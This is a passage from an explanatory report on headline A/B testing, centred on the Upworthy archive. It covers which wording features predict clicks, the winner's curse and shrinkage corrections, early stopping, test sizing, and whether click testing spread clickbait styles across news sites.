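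The confirmatory data rule out lucky patterns, but they came from the same site and months as the exploratory data, so they don't show that the effects hold elsewhere. Evidence from the Post also supports simplicity and numerals. Gligorić and colleagues report that their results for emotional words agree with Hagar and colleagues' findings from Chartbeat's tests of many publishers, but that their results for length do not.

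### How much the features explain together

On the whole, these effects are real but small. Detecting a 2.3% lift in a single test at Upworthy's average click rate would take about two million impressions per headline, more than 500 times the usual number. Researchers can detect it only by pooling thousands of tests.

A single feature of wording also explains very little of a headline's success. If the true click rates of headlines for one story have a standard deviation of 10% to 20%, as estimated earlier, an effect of 1.5% per standard deviation of negative words accounts for only 1% or 2% of that variation. A headline's simplicity accounts for even less.

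Combining features helps only to a limited extent. The estimates in the table imply that a headline would win about 70% of the time if it were longer than its rival and had "I", "she", "a" and a negative word, while the rival had none of these. But few pairs are so one-sided. In most, each headline has some of the favored features, or the two hardly differ on them.

Gligorić and colleagues tested how well all the listed wording features together predict which headline wins. They fitted their model to the exploratory pairs and used it to pick the winner in each confirmatory pair. It was right 54.4% of the time overall and 58.3% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps in click rate.

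An editor who followed the list through 100 two-headline tests would pick the headline with more clicks about 54 times, compared with 50 by flipping a coin. Noise in the click rates is not the main reason for this low accuracy. By the previous section's estimates, the truly better of two average headlines also gets the higher measured rate about 80% of the time, so a perfect judge would score near 80%. When the team fitted the model to the confirmatory pairs, which were more than four times as numerous, its accuracy did not rise significantly. They conclude that identifying the better headline from linguistic features is an inherently hard problem. That is true of these eleven features, but a headline's meaning and its fit with the story may matter much more than its pronouns.

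## Why does a winning headline usually do worse than its test predicted?

Editors can't reliably tell from wording alone which headline is better, so they run a test and keep the one with the highest click rate. The winner's click rate in the test is usually higher than its rate once the publisher shows it to everyone, even if the readers and the page stay the same.

A headline can win a test because it is good, because it happened to get receptive readers, or both. Picking the highest score favors both quality and luck, but only quality carries over to the next readers. An option chosen for its high score therefore tends to have a true value below that score, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

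### Four equally good headlines

Suppose an editor tests four headlines that all have a true click rate of 1.52%, and each gets 3,569 impressions, the archive's average. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 0.20 percentage points. The highest of four draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the center, so the winner will score about 0.21 points above its true rate, at 1.73%.

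That is an apparent lift of 14%, even though the four headlines are equally good. The lead over the three losers looks even bigger, about 19%, because they average slightly less than 1.52% in the test. After publication the winner gets 1.52%, as any of the others would have.

The same thing happens when the headlines differ. In every test, the highest measured rate is at least as high as the measured rate of the truly best headline, since that headline is one of the candidates. Its measured rate is right on average. So if μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the true rates, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the measured ones,

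average of max(m₁, m₂, …) ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂, …)

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the best headline always comes first in the test. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions such as the maximum.

It is easy to confuse overstating the winner's true rate with overstating the best true rate available. Suppose the winner measured 1.9% but has a true rate of 1.5%, while a losing headline has the best true rate, 1.6%. The test overstated the winner's rate by 0.4 points and the best available rate by 0.3. The 0.1-point difference is the *regret*, the value lost by choosing the wrong headline. Regret can't be negative, so the first error is always at least as large as the second. The publisher is disappointed by the first error, because the headline it chose does 0.4 points worse than the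 test predicted.

### How much of a lead is real?

Since real headlines do differ, part of a winner's lead usually survives. To estimate how much, suppose the true rates of headlines for one story follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and chance adds an error with standard deviation σ. Variances add, so the measured rates have variance τ² + σ², of which only τ² is real. When both parts follow bell curves, the best estimate of a headline's true effect is its measured effect multiplied by the real share of the variance:

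expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here "effect" means a headline's distance from the average for its story. The formula also works for the gap between two headlines, because both variances double and the fraction stays the same. The pull toward the average is called *regression to the mean*. It also applies to losing headlines, whose true rates tend to be better than their test scores.

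The ratio τ/σ compares the real differences with the noise, and the table shows how much it matters.

| τ/σ | Where such a ratio could arise | Share of a lead that is real | Expected true lead if the test shows 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Upworthy arms with at least 100 clicks, as fitted by Coey and Hung | 63% | 19% |
| 0.7 | An average Upworthy arm, if true rates vary by 10% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.3 | An arm with only nine clicks, if true rates vary by 10% | 8% | 2.5% |

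In the death-penalty test, "But This?" led by 39%, with 26 clicks against 19. If the true click rates of one story's headlines have a standard deviation of 10% to 20%, as estimated earlier, the formula cuts that lead to between 6% and 17%. "But This?" is still the better choice, but an editor shouldn't expect it to bring in 39% more readers.

The formula is less reliable for very large leads, because Coey and Hung found more extreme effects than a bell curve would predict. In the test with 120 clicks against 41, it would cut the measured lift from 187% to between about 50% and 110%, which is probably too large a reduction.

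### Why more headlines and smaller tests make it worse

The more headlines an editor tests, the more luck is likely to inflate the winner's score. At the archive's average size, the best of two equally good headlines scores about 8% above its true performance, and the best of ten about 21%. When the headlines differ in quality, testing more of them also finds better ones. The share of the winner's lead that is real stays the same, but the lead is larger, so the expected drop is larger too.

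Chartbeat reports that the winner's click rate is about 23% above the average headline's in tests of two headlines and typically more than 50% above it in tests of five. It attributes this to the variance in headlines' click-through rates. That explanation fits the figures, since the highest of five draws from a bell curve is, on average, about twice as far above the mean as the higher of two. But noise adds to that variance, and these figures don't show how much of the winner's lead comes from noise rather than real differences between headlines.

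The same problem affects Chartbeat's argument that testing keeps its value over time. Across more than a million tests, the company found an average lift of roughly 45% when a site started testing, and a headline other than the original won about 65% of the time. Both figures were the same two years later. But if every headline were equally good and tests averaged just under three headlines, a new headline would also win about 65% of the time. Noise doesn't fade as editors gain experience, so it could also explain why the figures held steady. Some of the 45% is surely real, but it is an average of winners' scores, so the sites probably gained less.

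Small tests exaggerate more because σ is larger. Accepting only statistically significant winners doesn't solve this. In a test of two average Upworthy arms, the gap has to be about 37% of the click rate to reach significance. A headline with a true lift of 10% can reach it only if its measured lead is, by chance, more than three times its true lead. The table shows what an editor would see, on average, when the better headline wins significantly.

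| True lift | Average measured lift among significant wins |
|---|---|
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 68% |

So a significant win in a test this size is little help in telling a true lift of 5% from one of 20%. Larger true effects can reach significance with less luck, and their measured lifts are less exaggerated.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss an extreme case from a website that publicizes successful tests. On the old version of a web page, 3 of 82 visitors took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 on the new version, a lift of 337% with a reported p-value of 0.009. The three had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at companies including Airbnb, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen an improvement near that size. They calculate that even if a third of such ideas truly worked, a significant win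 from a test this weak would have a 63% chance of being a false alarm.

False alarms in that strict sense may be less of a problem for headlines, because two different headlines rarely have exactly the same true click rate. The usual error is to overstate a real difference or get its direction wrong.

### Stopping while ahead

Upworthy's editors could stop a test at any time, which adds another layer of selection. The gap between two headlines fluctuates during a test, so when one looks like a clear winner, chance is likely to have inflated its lead.

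If an editor compares two identical headlines, checks the results ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant gap, they will declare a false winner about 19% of the time. The rate is 5% with a single check at the end and about 25% with twenty checks. Winners declared early also have the most exaggerated scores, because the gap has to be larger to be significant. A quarter of the way through an average Upworthy test, it has to be about 75% of the click rate, twice what is needed at the end.

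The archive's winners therefore call for some caution. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026), which tests whether simulated readers can rank headlines, counts a headline as a winner only if it beats every rival under a stricter threshold that accounts for multiple comparisons. But editors chose when to stop the tests, so the study does not claim to have verified that at most 5% of its winners are false.

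Some publishers' software is designed to stop tests early. *Bayesian A/B Testing Headlines* (Janssens, 2013) describes a test that USA Today Sports ran on a platform called Visual Revenue after the Super Bowl. The original headline, "What Harbaugh regrets about Super Bowl", had a click rate of 3.06%. The alternative, "John Harbaugh explains Super Bowl tirade", had a rate of 4.93%, which was 61% higher. After seven minutes, the software selected the second headline as the winner with 99.93% certainty. All readers then saw it for over an hour, and an editor made the change permanent.

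Janssens doesn't give the counts, but that certainty implies about 2,200 views of each headline. With so few views, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about 20% to 117%. If headlines at USA Today Sports differed about as much as Upworthy's, the regression formula would cut the 61% to between 25% and 45%. The new headline was probably better, but 61% is probably too high. Janssens also credits the change with tens of thousands of extra views, which is probably too high if it is based on a 61% lift.

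The software stopped when the gap in clicks crossed a threshold that depended on how many readers would still see the winner. Janssens recognizes that running an ordinary significance test until it succeeds produces too many false winners, and prefers a Bayesian method because it depends only on the data observed. This defense is good if the calculation starts from a realistic estimate of how much headlines differ, but the 99.93% came only from the test's own views and clicks. That amounts to assuming beforehand that a 61% lift is about as plausible as a 6% one, so the method doesn't correct for luck.

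Upworthy's editors were free to retest until a headline won, which can cause a similar problem. If each test of four equally good headlines has a one-in-five chance of a false positive, an editor who keeps testing has about an even chance of getting one within three rounds. New headlines may be better than the old ones, but the final test's score doesn't show how many earlier tests found no winner.

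### What happened when researchers repeated big wins

The best direct evidence for the winner's curse in online tests comes from tests of buttons. In 2023 the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a test in which rounding the corners of square web elements raised the click-through rate by 55%. The square version got 32 clicks from 445 visits, and the rounded one got 53 from 474. With so few visits, only a measured lift of about 52% or more would have been statistically significant.

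Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three much larger sites.

| Test | Size | Measured lift from rounding | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian home-improvement chain | 2.25 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain | 1.95 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

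Together, the three new tests show a lift of 0.21%, which could still be chance (p = 0.08). Kohavi and colleagues cite two more tests by Evidoo, a company that collects e-commerce experiments, with lifts of 0.68% and 0.07%. They calculate that if the true lift were 2%, a significant positive result from a test as small as the original would exaggerate it about 28 times on average.

The Norwegian tests weren't exact repeats of the original. The original site no longer exists, and its test counted clicks on a "Contact Us" button, while the Norwegian sites counted clicks on "add to cart" and changed their buttons from round to square. Luck in a small test easily explains a gap this wide. Rounded corners might have mattered more on the original site, but the difference between sites would have to be enormous to produce the same gap.

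*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in eight repeat tests of four popular ideas: rounded buttons, faster pages, changes to the coupon-code field, and a call-to-action button that stays on screen. The median test had 2.4 million users. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

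Winning headlines should keep more of their measured lead than winning design changes do. Changes to a site's design typically produce lifts below 1%, according to Kohavi and colleagues, while two headlines for the same story often differ by 10% or 20%. If the true effects of button changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the regression formula reduces the original 55% lift to less than 0.1%. For an average Upworthy test, the same formula would leave between a third and two-thirds of the winner's lead.

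### Has anyone retested Upworthy's winners?

No published study appears to have measured how much the click rates of Upworthy's winning headlines fell when new readers saw them. The archive has no click counts from after publication. Matias and colleagues note that the follow-up tests share content with earlier tests, so some may have reused a headline. But editors ran follow-up tests when the first result disappointed them, so the reused headlines would be a poor sample of winners.

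A later retest would also mix the winner's curse with real changes in what readers want. *TEA-Time* comes closest to studying this, but it compares groups of similar headlines, not the same headline twice. It used the difference measured between two groups in early 2014 to predict how that difference would change over the rest of the year. One method's predictions closely matched the pattern of later results for one pair of groups (a correlation of 0.97) but tended to move in the wrong direction for another (−0.87). A headline's advantage can evidently change in ways that are hard to predict, so a fall after the test isn't necessarily due to luck.

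Researchers could isolate the effect of luck by randomly splitting each headline's recorded impressions, along with their clicks, into two halves. The halves would act like two smaller tests of the same headlines on the same audience. Researchers would pick the winner in the first half and check its lead in the second. The average drop in that lead across thousands of tests would measure the winner's curse.

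Halving the sample doubles the noise variance, so this split would overstate the drop in a full-sized test. If a share h of the lead remains in the second pile, the bell-curve model implies that 2h / (1 + h) would remain after a full test. For example, if h is one-half, two-thirds of the lead would remain.

The calculation needs only the public counts, excluding the 22% of tests with doubtful randomization. However, it would miss the effect of early stopping. If an editor ended a test while a headline was on a lucky run, a random split would spread that luck across both parts of the data, and the headline would look better than it is in each. Measuring how much early stopping contributes to the drop would require showing the headlines to new readers.

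## Is it still right to pick the noisy winner, and what is it worth?

It is usually still right to pick the noisy winner. An editor who has to run one of several headlines only needs to know which is best, and the winner's curse distorts the size of a lead more than the order of the headlines.

Suppose the true click rates in an average four-headline Upworthy test have a standard deviation of 15%, the middle of the range estimated earlier. On average, the winner's measured click rate will be about 21% above that of the story's average headline, and its true rate will be about 11.5% above. The measured gain is nearly twice the true gain, but no other way of choosing from the test's counts would do better on average than picking the winner.

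### Why correcting the scores rarely changes the winner

When all the headlines are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies each one's distance from the average by the same fraction, which is 55% in this example. Headlines that measured 20% above average, 10% above and 10% below come out at 11% above, 5.5% above and 5.5% below. The order stays the same. Coey and Hung note that, with equal noise, a higher score means a higher expected true value whether or not the true effects follow a bell curve.

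The formula can change the ranking of headlines when some click rates are noisier than others. Suppose the average click rate for a story is 1.52%. One headline gets 18 clicks from 900 impressions (2.0%), and another gets 162 clicks from 9,000 (1.8%). The formula keeps only 24% of the first headline's lead over the average but 76% of the second's. Their expected true rates are 1.63% and 1.73%, so the editor should pick the second headline, even though its observed click rate is lower.

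Upworthy showed competing headlines to about equal numbers of readers, so this would rarely have mattered within a test. It matters more with software like Chartbeat's, which sends extra readers to the leading headline, and when a publisher compares winners from different tests. The order can also change if the publisher had reason to favor one headline beforehand, as in adaptive tests that start from a language model's predictions.

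### Regret and the two kinds of overstatement

As the previous section's example showed, a test can overstate both the winner's true rate and the best true rate available, and the difference between the two errors is the regret. Berman and colleagues write this as an identity. If m is the winner's measured rate, μ(chosen) its true rate, and μ(best) the true rate of the best headline in the test, then

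(m − μ(chosen)) − (m − μ(best)) = μ(best) − μ(chosen)

On the left, the bias against the best headline is subtracted from the bias against the chosen one. The right side is the regret.

For two headlines, the average regret is the true gap Δ times the probability of picking the worse one:

average regret = Δ × Φ(−Δ/s)

Here s is the standard error of the measured gap, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies this to two average Upworthy arms. The last three columns are averages over many repeated tests, given as percentages of the archive's average click rate. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

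| True lift | Chance of picking the worse headline | Bias against the chosen headline | Bias against the best headline | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 40% | 7.3% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 15% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A test can be quite bad at measuring a headline and still be decent at choosing one. The scores are most inflated when the headlines are equally good, and then a wrong choice loses no clicks. When the headlines are far apart, a wrong choice would lose many clicks but almost never happens. Regret, the clicks lost by picking the worse headline, peaks in between, at a true lift of about 14%, where it averages only 3.2% of the click rate.

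### Does the lead have to be significant?

If switching headlines takes no money or effort and neither was favored beforehand, the editor should run whichever is ahead, however small its lead. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues express this rule as a p-value threshold in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024). When true effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, the best rule is to adopt a change whenever its one-sided p-value is below 0.5, meaning it did better than the alternative. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), Goldberg and Johndrow arrived at a threshold of 0.45 for tests at eBay, also far looser than the usual 0.05.

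Even a small cost can greatly raise the evidence needed to justify adopting a change. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) works through an example based on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the average new idea was slightly harmful. If adopting an idea is free, the best p-value threshold is 0.32. If adopting it costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold drops to 0.0085. Replacing a headline costs a newsroom almost nothing, so it is much closer to the free case. The size of the winner's lead matters for other decisions, such as whether to keep paying for testing software.

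### Which correction suits which aim?

Berman and colleagues simulated many experiments and compared ways of correcting the winner's score. Choosing by the uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret, or tied for the lowest, throughout. Most corrections don't change which option is chosen, and those that use only part of the data to choose lead to worse choices. In the example with a true lift of 10%, choosing with data from half of the readers would raise the average regret from 3.0% to about 3.6%.

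*Cross-fitting* predicted the chosen arm's true performance with the least bias, unless the arms were far apart. Like the random split in the previous section, it picks the winner in one half of the data and scores it in the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. An editor can still choose the headline using data from all the readers and use cross-fitting only to forecast its clicks.

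In the largest of these simulated tests, which had 100 people, cross-fitting was the recommended method for gaps up to about 2.5 standard errors, and the uncorrected score was good enough for every purpose when the gap was about four. Two average Upworthy arms with a true lift of 10% to 20% are about half to one standard error apart, so cross-fitting should suit them.

Splitting the data in half can reduce bias but still give less accurate estimates, because each half gives a noisier score. In a simulation matched to tests on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, 82% of versions had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few arms, but shrinkage had the smallest squared error. With two to ten arms, the uncorrected scores still gave the lowest regret.

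### Learning from past tests

Shrinkage requires knowing how much true effects vary, and a single test says little about that. A publisher with thousands of old tests can estimate it from them, a method called *empirical Bayes*. It has three steps:

1. Collect the measured effect and standard error from each past test.
2. Find a distribution of true effects that, once noise is added, reproduces the spread of the measured effects. This distribution is the *prior*.
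3. For a new test, average all the possible true effects, giving more weight to those that are common in the prior and those that fit the new measurement well.

If g is the prior, s the standard error, and φ the bell curve, the expected true effect after measuring x is

∫ y g(y) φ((x − y)/s) dy ÷ ∫ g(y) φ((x − y)/s) dy

When g is itself a bell curve, this reduces to the shrinkage formula in the previous section.

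Coey and Hung applied the method to Upworthy's tests. They dropped every package with fewer than 1,000 impressions or 100 clicks, which left 4,677 tests with at least two packages. In each test, they compared the two packages with the most impressions. This selection made the tests unusually informative, but the study predates the 2024 correction, so some of them probably had faulty randomization.

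A bell-curve prior fitted badly because its tails were too thin for the extreme effects mentioned earlier. A blend of several bell curves with the same center but different widths fitted well, and so did a method that let the prior take any shape.

They then treated the blend as the truth and simulated new experiments. The task was to pick the best 10% of experiments, as a company might when it can only follow up on a few. These experiments differed in precision, so shrinkage could change the ranking. Regret was the loss compared with an ideal analyst who sees the same noisy results but knows the true prior.

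When the method fitted a blend, each tenfold increase in the number of experiments cut regret to about a tenth. With more data, the method makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones involve experiments closer to the cutoff, where a swap adds little regret. With the any-shape prior, regret fell similarly but stayed higher. A bell-curve prior beat ranking by raw scores, but regret never approached zero with either, however many experiments there were.

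The comparison somewhat favors the blend because a blend also generated the data, but it still shows that more data won't fix a prior of the wrong shape.

### Why very large leads deserve more trust

Under a prior with heavy tails, small measured leads shrink by a larger proportion than large ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true gap has a standard deviation of 12% of the average click rate for 95% of headline pairs and 50% for the other 5%. With two average Upworthy arms, the expected true gap is then about 6% when the measured gap is 20%, and about 87% when the measured gap is 100%. A single bell curve with the same overall variance would give 8% and 42%.

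Luck very rarely produces a 100% gap, so if one pair in twenty can differ that much, a real difference is far more likely. Luck would still be a plausible explanation if such large effects were almost unheard of.

A newer method gets a similar result with less computation. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, start from a spread of true effects τ learned from past tests, then widen it for any test with a large measured effect x:

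v = (x² + τ²) / 4

expected true effect = x × v / (v + s²)

With s at 19% and τ at 21%, the method shrinks a lead of 20% to about 7% and a lead of 100% to about 88%. Ordinary shrinkage would give 11% and 55%. The method's weakness is that x appears in both formulas, so it shrinks a score less when luck has pushed that score up. In simulations where the true effects followed the assumed bell curve, ordinary shrinkage was more accurate.

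The method did better on real data, though. Meta had repeated 167 experiments on new samples, and Mudd and colleagues used each experiment's first result to predict its second. Ordinary shrinkage lowered the average error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and the hybrid method lowered it by 21%. The repeats were noisy too, so even a perfect estimate would not have matched them exactly. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that 91% or 92% of the 90% intervals from all three approaches contained the repeat result.

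These corrections matter most when a company adds up its winners. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler estimated the total effect of features that met Amazon's launch criteria in 2023, and bell-curve shrinkage reduced that estimate by 59%. It also raised one product group's share of the total by around 40% and cut another's by about half. In simulations, shrinkage reduced the bias unless true effects varied more than twice as much as the company assumed. A publisher that adds up its winning lifts to decide what headline testing is worth needs the same kind of correction.

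### Many small tests or a few large ones?

A publisher with limited traffic also has to decide how much of it to give each test. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) studies this problem for a company with many ideas and a fixed pool of users. If very large successes are rare enough, the company should run a few big tests, because a small test of a typical idea is unlikely to change its decision and is therefore worth almost nothing. If the distribution of idea quality has heavy enough tails, most of the value comes from a few huge successes that even a small test can detect, so the company should try more ideas with fewer users each.

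*A/B Testing*, a 2018 draft, puts the dividing line at whether the distribution of effects has a finite third moment, which is the average of the cubed effect. Data from about 1,505 Bing experiments suggested tails much too heavy for that average to be finite. The draft concludes that the typical Bing test, with about 20 million users, was larger than necessary.

Upworthy's tails are heavier than a bell curve's, but Coey and Hung didn't estimate whether they are heavy enough to cross this threshold. That may not matter for headlines. The case for big tests comes from ideas that must overcome initial doubt, such as those at Bing, where the average idea is slightly harmful. No headline for a new story starts out favored, so even a little evidence helps an editor choose.

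With the 15% spread assumed at the start of this section, an average four-headline test gains about 11.5% over picking a headline at random. A test half that size gains 9.6%, and a perfect test would gain only 15.4%. If two stories have similar audiences, running a half-size test on each therefore gains more in total than running a full-size test on one. This holds even with a bell curve.

Sudijono and colleagues similarly found that Netflix should run many more, smaller tests if testing costs nothing, though costs complicate this. For a newsroom, the main extra work is writing more headlines. A publisher that already tests every story has a different reason to make its tests smaller, because more readers would then see the winning headline. That could matter at a site like Upworthy, where tests took up 22.9% of traffic.

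The winner of the half-size test would also have a more inflated score, about 25% above average when its true performance is 9.6% above. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that most research on designing A/B tests leaves out the interests of the people who run them. If a newsroom rewarded writers for their measured lifts, they would do best with small tests, even on stories where a larger test would have found a better headline.

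## Did testing for clicks push headlines toward clickbait?

A newsroom that rewards its writers for measured clicks may also change how they write. If tests favor headlines that tease, writers could learn to write clickbait, and rival sites could copy the style. Readers may eventually tire of it, and the platforms that send them to the articles may begin to penalize it.

Upworthy's history seems to fit every step of this loop, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Upworthy's tests slightly favored vaguer headlines. There is much less evidence that testing caused the wider change in how news sites write headlines.

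A *curiosity gap* headline withholds a key fact so that readers click to learn it. *Clickbait* exaggerates or withholds facts to win clicks, and the article then disappoints readers. A curiosity gap headline isn't clickbait if the article delivers what the headline promised.

### Upworthy's rise and decline

Upworthy's founders had one of their first successes when they renamed a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family." Aubin Le Quéré and Matias report that it drew 17 million views under the title "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got." By the end of 2013, according to Matias and colleagues, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. In 2014 the site reached about 50 million people a month.

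Many publishers adopted similar headlines, while other media organizations complained. Facebook began demoting clickbait in August 2014. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and pledged to change. The archive ends in April 2015. Facebook introduced a second measure against clickbait in August 2016. Upworthy merged with the media company Good Worldwide in 2017.

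The archive can't show whether the tests contributed to Upworthy's growth. Upworthy tested every article, so there is no untested group for comparison. The tests also measured clicks by people already on Upworthy's site, while much of the growth came from Facebook. Upworthy's writers prepared separate summaries for articles shared on social media, and its tests never included those summaries.

### Do readers click more when a headline withholds something?

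Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine published results from experiments that compared curiosity-style headlines with summaries. Curiosity headlines did significantly worse in three and significantly better in two. The other four showed no clear difference.

Joshua Scacco and Ashley Muddiman found a slight preference for summary headlines over questions. For a Center for Media Engagement study in January 2016, they showed 2,057 US adults three headlines each. One summary headline was "American Economy About to Boom Again." A second version put "Why the" in front of the same claim, and a third turned it into a question. The question format lowered people's stated willingness to read, share or otherwise engage with the story by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The "why" format made no clear difference.

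These effects are tiny. Turning a headline into a question lowered people's ratings of it by 0.04 points, while replacing a USA Today logo with BuzzFeed's lowered them by 0.14. People were also only saying what they would do with a hypothetical article, and they might click differently on a real one.

Scacco and Muddiman's later paper, *The curiosity effect* (2019), adds a field test on nine local newspaper websites, where readers' choices also favored summaries. The lab results suggest this was because summaries gave people enough information to expect a clear article, which made them more willing to engage with it. Readers of a local newspaper may also want to know what happened nearby, whereas Upworthy's visitors had usually come for something surprising or moving.

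Aubin Le Quéré and Matias propose a different explanation for the conflicting results. Most of the experiments labeled each headline as either a curiosity headline or a summary, but psychologists have found that curiosity depends on how much a person already knows. People are most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they are about half sure of it. More detail could make a headline more attractive if it reveals almost nothing, but remove the reason to click if it already reveals almost everything. Two experiments could get opposite results because their headlines started at different levels of vagueness.

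To test this, the researchers measured how much a headline reveals by its *concreteness*, or how easily a reader can picture what the words describe. They started with people's ratings of about 40,000 English words and two-word phrases, in which "tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. Software scores each headline by giving the names of people, places and organizations a 5, dropping most filler words, and averaging the remaining scores. It keeps words such as "this" and "she", which writers often use to hide what a headline is about. As a check, 176 people rated 320 Upworthy headlines, and their average ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.61.

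The researchers then analyzed 8,977 sets of headlines that shared a story and an image. They estimated what happens to the log-odds of a click when a headline is two standard deviations more concrete:

change = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness of the headlines in the test

When clicks are this rare, the change in log-odds is close to the relative change in the click rate. The table shows the results of applying the formula to different tests.

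| Average concreteness of the test | Effect of a more concrete headline on clicks |
|---|---|
| 2.06 (the vaguest test) | +5% |
| 2.81 | +0.5% |
| 3.08 (an average test) | −1% |
| 3.35 | −3% |
| 4.41 (the most concrete test) | −8% |

Within this one site's tests, the effect reverses at a concreteness of about 2.9, as the theory predicts. More detail clearly helped in the vaguest 8.7% of tests and clearly hurt in the most concrete 50.9%. Finding out whether this reversal explains the earlier conflict would require scoring the headlines from those experiments on the same scale.

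On average, vaguer headlines did slightly better in Upworthy's tests. But the effect varied so widely between tests that, by the model's estimates, the more concrete headline would do better in almost half of average tests. Some of this variation comes from other differences between the headlines.

The result also suggests that choosing headlines by clicks should push them toward a moderate level of detail, because a headline that is already too vague would lose to a clearer one. Upworthy's average test was already close to the level where clicks peak, which could be why further changes gained so little. The archive has no plain headlines as controls, so we can't tell how much Upworthy's overall style increased clicks compared with ordinary news headlines.

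Measuring concreteness also fails to detect some curiosity gaps. One of Facebook's examples of clickbait is a headline about a man who put garlic in his shoes before bed, with supposedly unbelievable results. Garlic, shoes and bed are all easy to picture, but the headline leaves out what happened to him, which a reader would want to know.

### Did writers learn the style from their tests?

Upworthy's writers could learn from the analytics for their own work, but most of the known effects of wording, such as the 2% gain from a negative word, are too small to notice that way. A writer is more likely to remember a headline that tripled the clicks and imitate whatever seems special about it, even if something else caused the increase.

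Upworthy's writers were already drafting teasing headlines before the archive begins, and a test can only compare the headlines that editors put into it. The tests may have strengthened a preference the staff already had.

Journalists can also adopt a style that brings no extra clicks. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes an earlier study in which journalists made headlines longer when rewriting them for online readers, though length had no effect on the click rate.

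Still, a style can spread without anyone understanding why it works. If publishers keep the winners and base new headlines on them, successful features will become more common. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) simulated this with 500 artificial readers on a social network. Each headline was a random combination of seven features, and the researchers estimated from Upworthy's data how much each feature attracted clicks. A reader who clicked could pass the headline on to neighbors in the network.

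Every few steps, the simulation produced a new headline by changing some features of an old one. In one version, headlines spread only when readers shared them. In the other, a publisher also ran tests and replaced its current headline when the new one had at least a 95% probability of being better. Over 100 runs of each version, the headlines that spread were more alike with testing than without it, because the publisher kept building on features that had succeeded early.

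The simulation shows that testing can reduce variety, but its assumptions make that outcome likely. All the simulated readers had the same fixed tastes, so they never grew bored with a feature, however often they saw it. The researchers call the results preliminary, and the simulation doesn't measure how much testing changed real headlines.

### Did other publishers copy it?

According to Matias and colleagues, many publishers imitated Upworthy's most widely shared headlines. These rivals could see which stories spread on Facebook but not the test results, so they couldn't tell how much of a story's success came from the wording of its headline.

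Nickl and colleagues looked for a broader change in about 40 million English-language headlines. Around 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News Australia, starting in 2000. The rest came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010. The researchers compared these with Upworthy's headlines and the titles of scientific papers.

News headlines grew by roughly five words over two decades. They also became more negative and more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun, or a word such as "why" or "what". About half of New York Times headlines were noun phrases in 2000, but such headlines later became much less common. On many of these measures, news headlines became less like scientific titles and more like Upworthy's headlines.

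The same broad trends appeared in outlets across the political spectrum, though negative and full-sentence headlines increased most in right-leaning ones. Outlets rated high for journalistic quality differed little from those rated lower. The trends also held within sections of The New York Times, so a change in the subjects covered doesn't explain them.

But becoming more like Upworthy on these measures doesn't make a headline clickbait. The researchers give "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt" as an example of a traditional headline. Adding "is" before "in doubt" would make it more like an Upworthy headline on three measures, because it would be longer, have a verb and be a full sentence, but it still wouldn't withhold any information.

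The timing also makes it hard to blame testing for the whole change. The data begin 12 years before Upworthy's founding and about 15 years before The New York Times began testing headlines on its homepage. The main analysis fits a single trend to each feature over the whole period, so it can't show whether headlines changed faster once publishers started testing.

Other causes are also plausible. Websites removed the space limits that print headlines had to fit. Articles in The New York Times got longer too, which headline testing doesn't directly explain. Online writing in general may also have become more conversational.

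Social media also changed what a headline has to do. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* (2017) describes how people used to buy a newspaper and scan its headlines for something to read, but now often come across a single article that someone has shared. Without the rest of the newspaper around it, a headline may need more words to make sense or attract attention.

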